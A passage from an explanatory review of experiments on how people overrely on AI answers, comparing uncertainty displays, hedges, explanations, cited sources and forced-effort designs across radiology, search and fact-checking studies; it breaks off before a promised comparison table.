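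Heatmaps may help radiologists as well, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, which reports on a 2026 study led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms unaided, then with an AI's suggested category, and finally with both the category and a coloured overlay (the heatmap) showing which areas had influenced the AI. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the suggestions by one category. When the radiologists saw the suggestion before deciding, they followed 36.1% of the wrong suggestions without the heatmap and 17.8% with it.

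The radiologists always used the heatmaps last, after seeing the images twice and working with the AI once, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Radiologists can also easily be off by one category without any AI, so the 36.1% may include some readings that would have been wrong anyway. Because the study had so few readers and so many planted errors, it is better evidence that heatmaps can help than of how much they help. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) similarly found that wrong AI results led radiologists reading chest X-rays into errors less often when a box showed which area the result referred to.

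Both displays show the reader where to look, but written reasons may work differently. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 study of readers working with language models. In that study, better-written reasons made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but increased the odds of accepting incorrect ones by about 70%. Expertise roughly halved the odds of accepting an incorrect suggestion.

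In the experiments of *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, strong warnings that the system could be wrong reduced overreliance but never eliminated it. *The message matters* (2024) tested a written recommendation beside the mammogram instead of a mark on it. The wording affected how many cancers people missed, but they still relied on the message too much. A message beside the image can't draw the eye to the wrong part of the breast, so distraction cannot be the only cause of overreliance.

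Designers can also change when the marks appear. Radiologists call a system a concurrent reader if its marks are visible from the start, and a second reader if they appear only after an unaided search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026) explains that a second reader lets radiologists finish their usual search first, while a concurrent reader may change how they search. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), people who searched first and saw the marks afterwards missed fewer cancers, with no increase in false alarms.

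Pesapane's study found almost no such benefit. Radiologists who had already made a correct assessment changed it to match a wrong suggestion in 33.9% of cases, nearly as often as they followed wrong suggestions that they saw first. The two findings are compatible if looking at the image before seeing the AI's output mainly protects the search for cancers. Someone who has already looked over the whole image has had a fair chance to notice a cancer the AI leaves unmarked, so seeing the AI's marks afterwards can do less harm. But the radiologists in Milan were judging how suspicious an image looked, and a wrong suggestion can still change that judgement after the search is over.

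A more thorough approach is to keep the person's and the algorithm's judgments separate until both are complete. Neuroscience News' *Face Recognition Experts Perform Better with AI as Partners* reports a 2018 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and three universities, in which professional face examiners were most accurate when paired with an algorithm rather than with another person. The researchers combined the two sets of ratings mathematically afterwards, and the examiners never saw the algorithm's ratings, so they could not be swayed by them.

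## Whether showing the system's uncertainty helps

An uncertainty display is a colour, label, percentage or phrase that shows how sure the system is of an answer. It helps people find errors only if it lowers their confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones. Language models' own probabilities seem an obvious thing to display, because they separate right answers from wrong ones better than readers do.

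### Coloured figures and a second query

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. If "47" has a probability of 90% as the start of the figure for a car's cargo space, few other tokens were likely, whereas at 30%, several were. Token probability measures how predictable the text is, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. A model that has learned a common mistake may repeat it with high probability, and a true sentence may contain improbable words because it could be phrased in many ways.

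Spatharioti and colleagues used token probabilities in a follow-up to their car experiment. They asked 120 American online workers to compare pairs of SUVs in three tasks, using a search tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain answers. Another saw a red highlight on any measurement whose token had a probability of 50% or less, and a third saw the same red highlights plus green ones on the other measurements. The last task again involved the Toyota 4Runner.

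All three groups did well on the first two tasks. On the 4Runner task, 26% of people who saw plain answers chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% of those who saw red and green highlights.

Follow-up questions in the query logs may explain this. Nineteen people in the plain group began the last two tasks by asking the tool outright to compare the vehicles. All 19 got the first of these tasks right and the second wrong, and only two asked a meaningful follow-up question. Among people with highlights who began the same way, 5 of 24 followed up when the answer was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. The colours therefore prompted more checking where it was needed, without clearly lowering people's ratings of the tool's reliability.

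However, the researchers had arranged for the errors to coincide with low confidence. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the last task, so the first reply was often wrong and marked in red, and a second query usually returned the right figures. In the earlier formula for corrected errors (*q × s × n*), the colours only had to raise *q*, the share of wrong answers that people checked, because *s*, the chance that a check would supply the right information, was already close to 1. The experiment shows that people respond to a good warning when one more query can correct the error, but it can't show how often real warnings would coincide with real errors. Even in these favourable conditions, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong vehicle.

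### Doubt expressed in words

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges, phrases that express doubt. Their 404 American participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional search tool. The researchers had chosen these answers, four right and four wrong, from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. For two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but...").

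| | No AI | AI without hedges | AI with general hedges | AI with first-person hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer, out of 5 | – | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Final answer correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Willingness to use the tool, out of 5 | – | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy by nearly nine points. General hedges had weaker effects that could be due to chance. Participants who saw general hedges more often attributed the tool's doubt to conflicting information or a hard question, while those who saw first-person hedges more often attributed it to the tool itself. A problem with the tool is presumably the better reason to look elsewhere. But companies may have a reason to avoid first-person hedges, since people who saw them were less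 willing to use the tool.

People with no AI were the most accurate. They were also faster, taking 1.57 minutes per question compared with 2.13 for people who saw AI answers without hedges. First-person hedges therefore restored most of the accuracy people lost when using the AI, but gave them no advantage over ordinary searching.

That comparison depends heavily on the AI being wrong half the time. On questions the AI got right, people who saw its unhedged answers were correct 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for people without it. On questions it got wrong, the figures were 33.0% and 64.7%. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, it would raise their accuracy as long as it was wrong less than about 25% of the time. If it was wrong 10% of the time, they would gain about six percentage points.

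The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges helped by prompting people to check other sources, some of which exposed an error. In the first-person group, people said they had used their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. When the tool gave a wrong answer without a hedge, this group still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. Occasional hedges may therefore make people warier of all the tool's answers.

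Random hedges can also lower users' accuracy, because some fall on right answers. Within the first-person group, a hedge raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. For general hedges, the figures were 15.2 and 11.7 points. At those rates, adding a first-person hedge improves accuracy only if more than about 26% of the hedged answers are wrong, and adding a general one only if more than about 43% are. These estimates are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis, and they leave out any effect on unhedged answers. They still suggest that hedging every answer could lower accuracy when a tool is usually right.

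### Displays that barely separate right from wrong

The largest experiment on these displays found little evidence that they help. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as advice to water the snake plant every day or to start the drug at five times the correct dose. The answer appeared alone, with a confidence rating (such as "high", "low", 85% or 30%), with icons for its sources, or with source icons and a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

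People rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63. No type of uncertainty display reliably changed these ratings compared with the other types or with no display. The level of confidence shown mattered a little, with answers averaging 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. That difference is about as large as the one between right and wrong answers.

The researchers assigned confidence levels regardless of whether answers were correct, so the experiment did not test a display that was usually right. Its results still allow a rough estimate for a perfect display, which would show high confidence for every right answer and low confidence for every wrong one. Because the effects of confidence and correctness were independent, the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers would have been about 0.3 points instead of 0.15. Given how widely the ratings varied,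 that would raise the AUC from about 0.55 to 0.59.

Real users might respond more strongly. Participants could not click on anything, had no decision to make, and each saw only one answer, so they could not compare a confident answer with a doubtful one. Some of the variation in ratings also came from differences between people rather than from doubts about particular answers.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 Americans eight medical questions much like those used by Kim and colleagues, along with answers from GPT-4o mini. Participants could check the answers using links and a Google search panel. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on individual words based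 on their token probability. The scores came from the model, and the researchers did not pick answers for which the scores were good.

| Display | Confidence in right AI answers, out of 5 | Confidence in wrong AI answers, out of 5 | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.20 | 2.80 | 82% | 53% |
| One score for the answer | 3.91 | 3.09 | 77% | 44% |
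| Score for each step | 3.72 | 3.15 | 82% | 49% |
| Shading on each word | 4.14 | 3.18 | 88% | 42% |

None of the uncertainty displays significantly changed overall accuracy. The gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was largest for people who saw no display, though the researchers did not find that the displays reliably changed it. That group's gap was 1.4 points, about nine times the gap in the screenshot experiment. The two experiments had different questions and participants, but the ability to look things up probably accounts for much of the difference.

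Word shading made people agree with the AI more often, on 73% of questions compared with 67% without an uncertainty display. This is possibly because most words in a fluent answer are highly predictable, so most of the text has little or no shading and looks approved. Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only the measurements, which people needed to check. They also mention earlier work in which programmers benefited more from highlights on code likely to need editing than from highlights based on token probability.

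*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 400 people answered law school admission questions, then saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time. Highlighting uncertain words made people more likely to stick to their own answer when the advice was wrong, but they also tended to do so when it was right. A plain reminder to verify the information, identical on every answer, made people less likely both to follow wrong advice and to reject right advice. The reminder didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so it must have made people think harder about the advice. The researchers caution that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every time. On a second task, estimating quantities, neither method helped people judge when to follow the advice.

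### When the label is right and when it is wrong

People can respond strongly to a confidence label even when it is a poor guide. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. A label showed the AI's confidence in each answer as high, moderate or low. The label fitted on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was the wrong way round on seven and moderate on the other five.

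Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence labels matched its accuracy, but by only two when the labels were reversed. People who started with a wrong answer mostly switched to the AI's right answer when it was labelled high confidence, but mostly kept their own when it was labelled low confidence. People who started with the right answer usually resisted wrong advice, but gave in considerably more often when it was labelled high confidence. Similarly, in the face-matching experiment described earlier, random scores changed how similar the faces looked to people.

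The paper calls the two kinds of label "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but it varied something closer to discrimination. The labels helped when they were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The 20-point gain also came from labels that were never misleading, which no real system can offer. The study paired each kind of label with different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

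Showing the system's uncertainty can help only if the underlying confidence score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, users understand what the display means, and they can do something useful when the score is low.

### Whether the scores are good enough

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model how sure it is, but its reply is often a poor guide to whether it is right. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering systems from six AI developers. When the evidence was buried, the systems gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more out of 100, and only 9% a confidence below 50. A display that turned red below 50 would have missed about nine in ten of these errors. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) found an extreme case in a language model that runs on users' own devices. Its stated confidence on factual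 questions averaged 98.8% and distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.47).

Token probabilities usually predict whether an answer is right better than stated confidence does. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested four models on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.80, while confidence that the models stated on a scale of labelled levels had AUCs of 0.53 to 0.65. Stated confidence was the better predictor of whether the model would later choose to give its answer to a user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran suggests that it reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right. Many widely used models don't make their token probabilities available, so anyone building a display on top of them can use only stated confidence.

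*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling, and give a probability for each. It was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it did settle (AUC 0.71). Its probabilities were therefore much too high to take literally, but still useful for deciding which conjectures to try first.

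Training can widen the gap between a model's confidence in its right answers and in its wrong ones. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model's average confidence before training was about 93% on right answers and 84% on wrong ones, a gap of nine points. After training, the gap was 16 to 36 points, depending on the set of questions.

Even a fairly good score produces many false warnings when errors are rare. In the earlier example of 100 answers, ten wrong, GPT-4o's own probabilities would have put between five and six of the errors among the 20 least certain answers. If a display flagged those 20, only about 27% of the flags would be correct. If each flag were a first-person hedge with the effects that Kim and colleagues measured, the gains on wrong answers would almost exactly cancel the losses on right ones. If the flags were general hedges instead, people would be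 slightly less accurate than with no flags.

Flagging fewer answers would make a larger share of the flags correct but leave more errors unmarked. Users might then assume that unflagged answers are safe, just as radiologists search less carefully where the AI has marked nothing. If the system flags too many answers, users may start ignoring the flags, as radiologists probably did with the false marks of early detection systems.

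### What "85% confident" means

Before their experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs for displaying a chatbot's confidence. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred percentages to words because they seemed more exact. But they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate, or the proportion that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already done the checking: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during their interview.

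These readings lead to different behaviour. Suppose a chatbot is 85% confident about the dose of a drug. Someone who reads this as a 15% chance of error has good reason to check, since the mistake could be serious. Someone who thinks 85% of the answer is accurate may assume the dose is right and some side detail is wrong. Someone who thinks the system has verified the answer won't check. If the score only measures whether the answer matches its source, a false answer can score 100%, as the one about the invented hot-dog championship would have.

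A single number may also hide doubt about the one claim the user needs, for example when an answer contains nine certain claims and one doubtful one. One interviewee suggested marking the less certain passages and asking users to fact-check them. Spatharioti and colleagues did something similar with the measurements. They also tried schemes with more than two colours, but these worked less well in pilot tests.

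Words are no more precise than numbers, because people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. But a phrase such as "I'm not sure" at least doesn't imply that the system has verified its answer.

Experience could teach users what a score means if they later learned which answers were right. When Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot had been correct, trust fell sharply for wrong answers, and high confidence made the fall steeper. The displays themselves no longer affected how much people trusted the chatbot. In the interviews, one person said a confident wrong answer would probably make them stop using AI altogether. People seldom get such corrections in ordinary searches, so a tool could show too much confidence for a long time before its users noticed.

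### What the user can do next

The hedged explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested did not raise people's own scores, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't give them a better one. In the car experiment, however, users could ask again and get the right figure.

An expression of uncertainty can encourage people to open a source. In a pilot study by Sohn, Hong and Park, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a chatbot answered quiz questions with a link that either supported the answer or was irrelevant. People checked the link for 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" and 30% of those that didn't. After checking, they accepted 58% of the answers with a relevant source and 16% of those with an irrelevant one. The study had only six participants, so it can't establish the size of the effect, but it suggests that a hedge and a link may work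 better together than either does alone.

A more elaborate display can have the opposite effect. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw the diagram of scored steps clicked on links for about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no display, and ran web searches for 25% instead of 34%. They were also more likely to say they had relied on the AI, and they were no more accurate. Studying the diagram may have felt like checking the answer, but everything in it came from the same model, which could be wrong about its own reasoning.

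A display is more useful if it gives the reason for the doubt. Li and Aral's orange highlights, for example, marked claims on which online sources conflicted. A warning like this can link straight to the conflicting page, so the user knows why to check the claim and where. It also doesn't depend on the model's confidence, so it can flag an error even when that confidence is high, provided that someone has published the right answer.

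## Whether evidence, explanations or added effort reduce overreliance

A search tool can give users an answer, an explanation of why to believe it, or evidence to judge for themselves. In most experiments, written explanations of search results made people more willing to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations did help people catch errors in the maze experiments, where the AI's highlighted route visibly passed through a wall whenever it was wrong. Written explanations seldom reveal mistakes so plainly.

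### Three kinds of help with the same answers

Irons and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. People judged an AI's answers with the help of a whole article, three passages from it or a second AI's explanation. Each of the 162 participants judged 15 answers, supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals. One article described how conservationists in Scotland protected the capercaillie, a large grouse. When the question was what technology the conservationists used, the right answer was camera traps and the wrong one was drones with thermal cameras. The AI's real answers were all correct, so the researchers had the model write plausible wrong ones and used them for 30% of the answers.

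The passages were the paragraphs that best matched the wording of the answer. The middle rows of the table are calculated from the acceptance and accuracy rates, assuming that exactly 30 in 100 answers were wrong.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted, out of 70 | 64 | 59 | 69 |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 30 | 22 | 24 | 12 |
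| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |

People with explanations missed 18 of every 30 wrong answers, compared with eight for people with the article and six for people with the passages. The group with explanations also accepted nearly every right answer, so its average accuracy doesn't show this problem. Someone who looked only at average accuracy and confidence would choose the explanations, which cut the time per judgement by 45%, compared with 28% for the passages.

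People given explanations did not trust them any more than others trusted the articles or passages. But they trusted the AI that supplied the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people given the article and 4.3 among people given the passages. Irons and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which people accept more answers, infer that the AI must be accurate, and then examine the next answer less critically.

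People who saw the passages also rejected more right answers, 11 of every 70, compared with six for people who had the whole article. The researchers suspect that people tended to reject an answer when three paragraphs were not enough to confirm it.

In an exploratory analysis, the differences between groups also depended on the kind of answer. For short answers, such as where a study took place, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, people given explanations were less accurate than people given the whole article. People given passages were also somewhat less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance.

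The experiment's design made the explanations look worse than they might have. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify every answer. Although it sometimes objected anyway, an independent checker would presumably object more often, so the experiment provides little evidence about using one AI to check another. It is a better model of a search tool that explains its own answers.

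Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had found much the same pattern with 80 people and an older version of ChatGPT. Participants judged the truth of claims that other people had deliberately made hard to check. Accuracy was 74% with ChatGPT's explanations and 73% with Wikipedia passages, but people took 1.01 minutes per claim with explanations and 2.53 with passages. When the explanation was right, people who read it were correct 87% of the time, compared with 79% for people with passages. When it was wrong, they were correct 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people with passages and 49% for people with no help. People with explanations spent about as long on wrong ones as on right ones, and many said that an explanation had convinced them because it quoted a source.

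### Evidence without a verdict

Explanations may fail to reduce overreliance because they support only a single conclusion. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) argues that most decision aids explain only the machine's recommendation and offer nothing useful about the alternatives.

Si and colleagues tested one remedy, which was to show some participants an argument that the claim was true beside an argument that it was false. This reduced overreliance, but people were no more accurate than with the passages. ChatGPT sometimes generated weak arguments for the incorrect side. For example, its argument against the true claim that Neptune has more than 13 moons was that Neptune has 14.

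Another remedy is to show the evidence and leave out the conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Paid online raters judged whether sentences from real chatbot replies were accurate. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about, on which its verdict was right only 60.5% of the time. Each of the ten experiments used a different group of about 72 raters. One group had no help from the AI, and each of the others saw a different selection or arrangement of its output.

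Raters who saw only search results and word-for-word quotations, not the AI's verdict, were correct 79.3% of the time when that verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for raters with no help. When the verdict was wrong, they were correct 64.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% for raters with no help, a difference that could easily be chance.

No other version did both. Raters who saw the verdict, the reasoning and the evidence did best when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score also caused overreliance, but a verdict alone did not clearly do so. This suggests that people were misled mainly when something shown with the verdict made it look well founded.

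Raters who saw two opposing cases, or search results without selected quotations, did about as well as raters with no help. They may have ignored what they saw. The opposing cases contained twice as much text as any other version.

An AI may find the right page and draw the wrong conclusion from it, so its evidence can be useful even when its verdict is wrong. But this result may not fully apply to search. The raters' job was to check sentences, and they could do their own research online. Someone who asks a search tool a question usually wants an answer and may not read three quotations to work it out.

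The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, after many raters had gained experience, unaided accuracy across all sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and the full output, with verdict and confidence score, lowered it.

Jain and colleagues also tried using the AI's verdict wherever it was confident and having people judge the remaining 15% of sentences. When raters who saw the evidence decided those sentences by majority vote, the combined verdicts were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. A search tool could do something similar by answering directly when its confidence is high and putting quotations first when it is low. The gain would probably be smaller, because a search user is one person rather than a panel, and because the researchers chose the cut-off using the same sentences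 they tested it on.

### Explanations and sources compared

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from that of sources. They gave 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta answered half of them correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither. Participants then gave their final answer and rated their confidence in it.

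| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Confidence when Theta was right, out of 7 | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence when Theta was wrong, out of 7 | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by six percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten. Adding an explanation to an answer with sources reversed most of that drop, raising agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%.

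The confidence ratings show a weaker benefit. With the answer alone, people were more confident when Theta was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the false answers often sounded more plausible. With sources, people were more confident when Theta was right, but only by 0.07 points, or 0.22 when an explanation was added. Although sources helped some people avoid Theta's errors, average confidence on the questions it got wrong rose from 4.92 to 5.43 when sources were present.

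This fits the earlier finding that links slightly raise trust even in people who never open them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't, though more careful people may have clicked more. Even those who clicked were wrong on nearly two-thirds of these questions, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

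Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave the answer as yes, but then listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the consistent ones. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions.

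Placing the source text where people will see it may help more than a link. People interviewed by Warren and colleagues asked for short extracts from the source so they could check a claim without leaving the page. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of showing sources in a chatbot. Pop-up cards made it easy to check a claim in passing. But as the number of citations grew, people who saw the sources in a sidebar aligned with the text scored higher on critical thinking and on synthesizing the material. Software assigned those scores, which don't measure whether people caught more errors.

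### Making people decide first or wait

If people don't read the evidence carefully, a designer can try to make them think before they accept an answer. Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. They come from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist or pause before settling on a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 American online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

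The three kinds of added effort worked about equally well. When the AI was wrong, people who had to make an effort followed its choice of ingredient to remove 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the suggestion at once. They picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for the other group. People with no AI were right 49% of the time, so added effort recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

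Over all the meals, however, people found the ingredient 57% of the time with added effort and 56% without it. Since the AI was wrong on six of the 24 scored questions, these averages imply that people who had to make an effort were about five points less accurate when the AI was right (67% instead of 72%). The estimate is rough, but it would explain why catching more errors did not improve the overall result. On the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, added effort makes it harder to rely on the AI's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

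People found the designs more complex when they required effort, and the more people liked and trusted a system, the worse they tended to do when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by customer ratings would therefore tend to choose one that leads users to accept more errors.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that added effort helped most among people who enjoy hard thinking, but that depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, these people went from 2% to 11% correct on the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. Others went from 3% to 6%, a change that could be due to chance. Both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient.

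Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three designs of this kind failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Explaining only part of the AI's solution, so that people had to work out the rest, reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions, but according to *AI Watchdog*, showing the complete solution worked even better. As with the mazes, people could check these solutions against the problem itself.

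Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't necessarily make people better at judging their own decisions. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, all participants answered first, and in some conditions they became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice. For radiologists, looking at an image before seeing the AI's output seems to protect their search for cancers better than it protects their judgement of how suspicious an image looks.

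### Added effort in search

In the meal task, people could use the 30-second wait to study the photograph and form an opinion. Most searches offer nothing similar to study. Someone who wants to know whether a treatment works, for example, could only guess while waiting, and that guess may be of little use.

Delaying an answer may even make it seem better. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use a chatbot for writing or advice, with a wait of two, nine or 20 seconds before each reply. People who waited two seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer did. Those with longer waits often took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating. The study did not test whether people caught errors, but a delay that makes answers seem more thoughtful is a doubtful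 way to reduce overreliance.

The clearest test in search is an experiment by Bink and colleagues in which 92 people saw a false AI summary and also had a coaching chatbot. The chatbot declined to answer the health question. It asked people how they would judge a source and suggested strategies such as looking for information about it on other sites. In this group, 52.2% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who saw the false summary without a coach and 65.9% of those who saw only links. The nine-point gain over the summary alone could easily be chance in groups of this size. The researchers say the coach brought performance back to the level of ordinary links, because the remaining difference did not meet their strict statistical threshold (p = 0.043, against a required 0.0125). But the coached group still scored nearly 14 points lower than the links group, which is too large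 a gap to count as equal performance.

The coaching seems to have replaced the checking it recommended. Nearly everyone who used the chatbot did so before searching, and conversations lasted about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 42.4% of the group with the coach opened any search result, compared with 64.2% of people with the summary and no coach. Fatigue is one possible explanation. Another is that the researchers designed the coach to teach restraint in clicking, among other habits.

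It also did not reduce people's preference for hearing that a treatment works. Across the experiment, 89.4% of people answered correctly about the treatment that worked (melatonin for jet lag), but only 41.7% and 32.6% did so for the two that didn't. Results that said only "yes" were about twice as common as results that said only "no", but they drew 56.0% of first clicks, while the "no" results drew 1.8%.

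Confidence averaged 5.08 out of 7 with the coach, which was not significantly different from the other groups. Some participants valued being made to think, but others were annoyed. One told the chatbot, "this isnt helping, if i knew that i wouldnt need you".

Smaller studies show more encouraging results for engagement than for accuracy. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), prompts to pause and consider other perspectives led 40 students to explore more topics and ask more follow-up questions. But asking the same tool more questions won't necessarily expose its errors. *LLM-box vs Thinking-box* (2026) tested checkpoints that prompted 16 people to verify a text line by line without telling them what was wrong. They became better at filtering out distorted claims, but the task took more time and mental effort than it did with an AI that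 judged the text.

Both the coach and the checkpoints require effort from users on every answer. Users would have less work if the tool required effort only on subjects where it is weak or the user is likely to know better, but the tool would have to be able to identify those subjects.

### When more doubt is worth its cost

Designs that make people catch more errors often make them reject more right answers as well. Whether they raise overall accuracy then depends on how often the tool is wrong. For any two designs, let *w* be the extra accuracy that the more cautious one gives when the tool is wrong, and *v* the accuracy that it gives up when the tool is right. The cautious design does better overall when:

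**error rate > v / (v + w)**

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people were 19 percentage points more accurate with passages than with explanations when the explanation was wrong, and eight points less accurate when it was right. At those rates, passages give higher overall accuracy if more than about 30% (8/27) of explanations are wrong.

| More cautious design | Alternative | Error rate above which caution raises accuracy |
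|---|---|---|
| Whole article (Irons and colleagues) | AI explanation | 18% |
| Added effort (Buçinca and colleagues) | Suggestion shown at once | 21% |
| Three passages (Irons and colleagues) | AI explanation | 26% |
| Passages (Si and colleagues) | AI explanation | 30% |
| Sources alone (Kim and colleagues) | Sources and explanation | 43% |

If only 10% of the answers in the experiment by Irons and colleagues had been wrong, and people had behaved the same way with this more accurate tool, those given explanations would have been the most accurate, at about 92%. People given the article would have reached 89% and people given the passages 84%. Defenders of reliance can therefore argue that explanations are the better design for simple questions that a tool usually gets right.

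But this calculation counts every mistake as equally bad. Accepting a wrong drug dose may harm someone, while doubting a correct one may only mean spending a few minutes asking a pharmacist. Where a missed error does much more harm than a needless doubt, the cautious design is worth using even at a far lower error rate.

Two studies found exceptions to the trade-off. In the study by Jain and colleagues, quotations improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably reduce it when the AI was wrong. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer helped whether the answer was right or wrong. With sources, people took about 11 seconds longer per question when the answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong, so they spent the extra time mostly on the wrong answers, where they needed it.

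The table below compares the designs, along with the colour highlighting from the second car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues.

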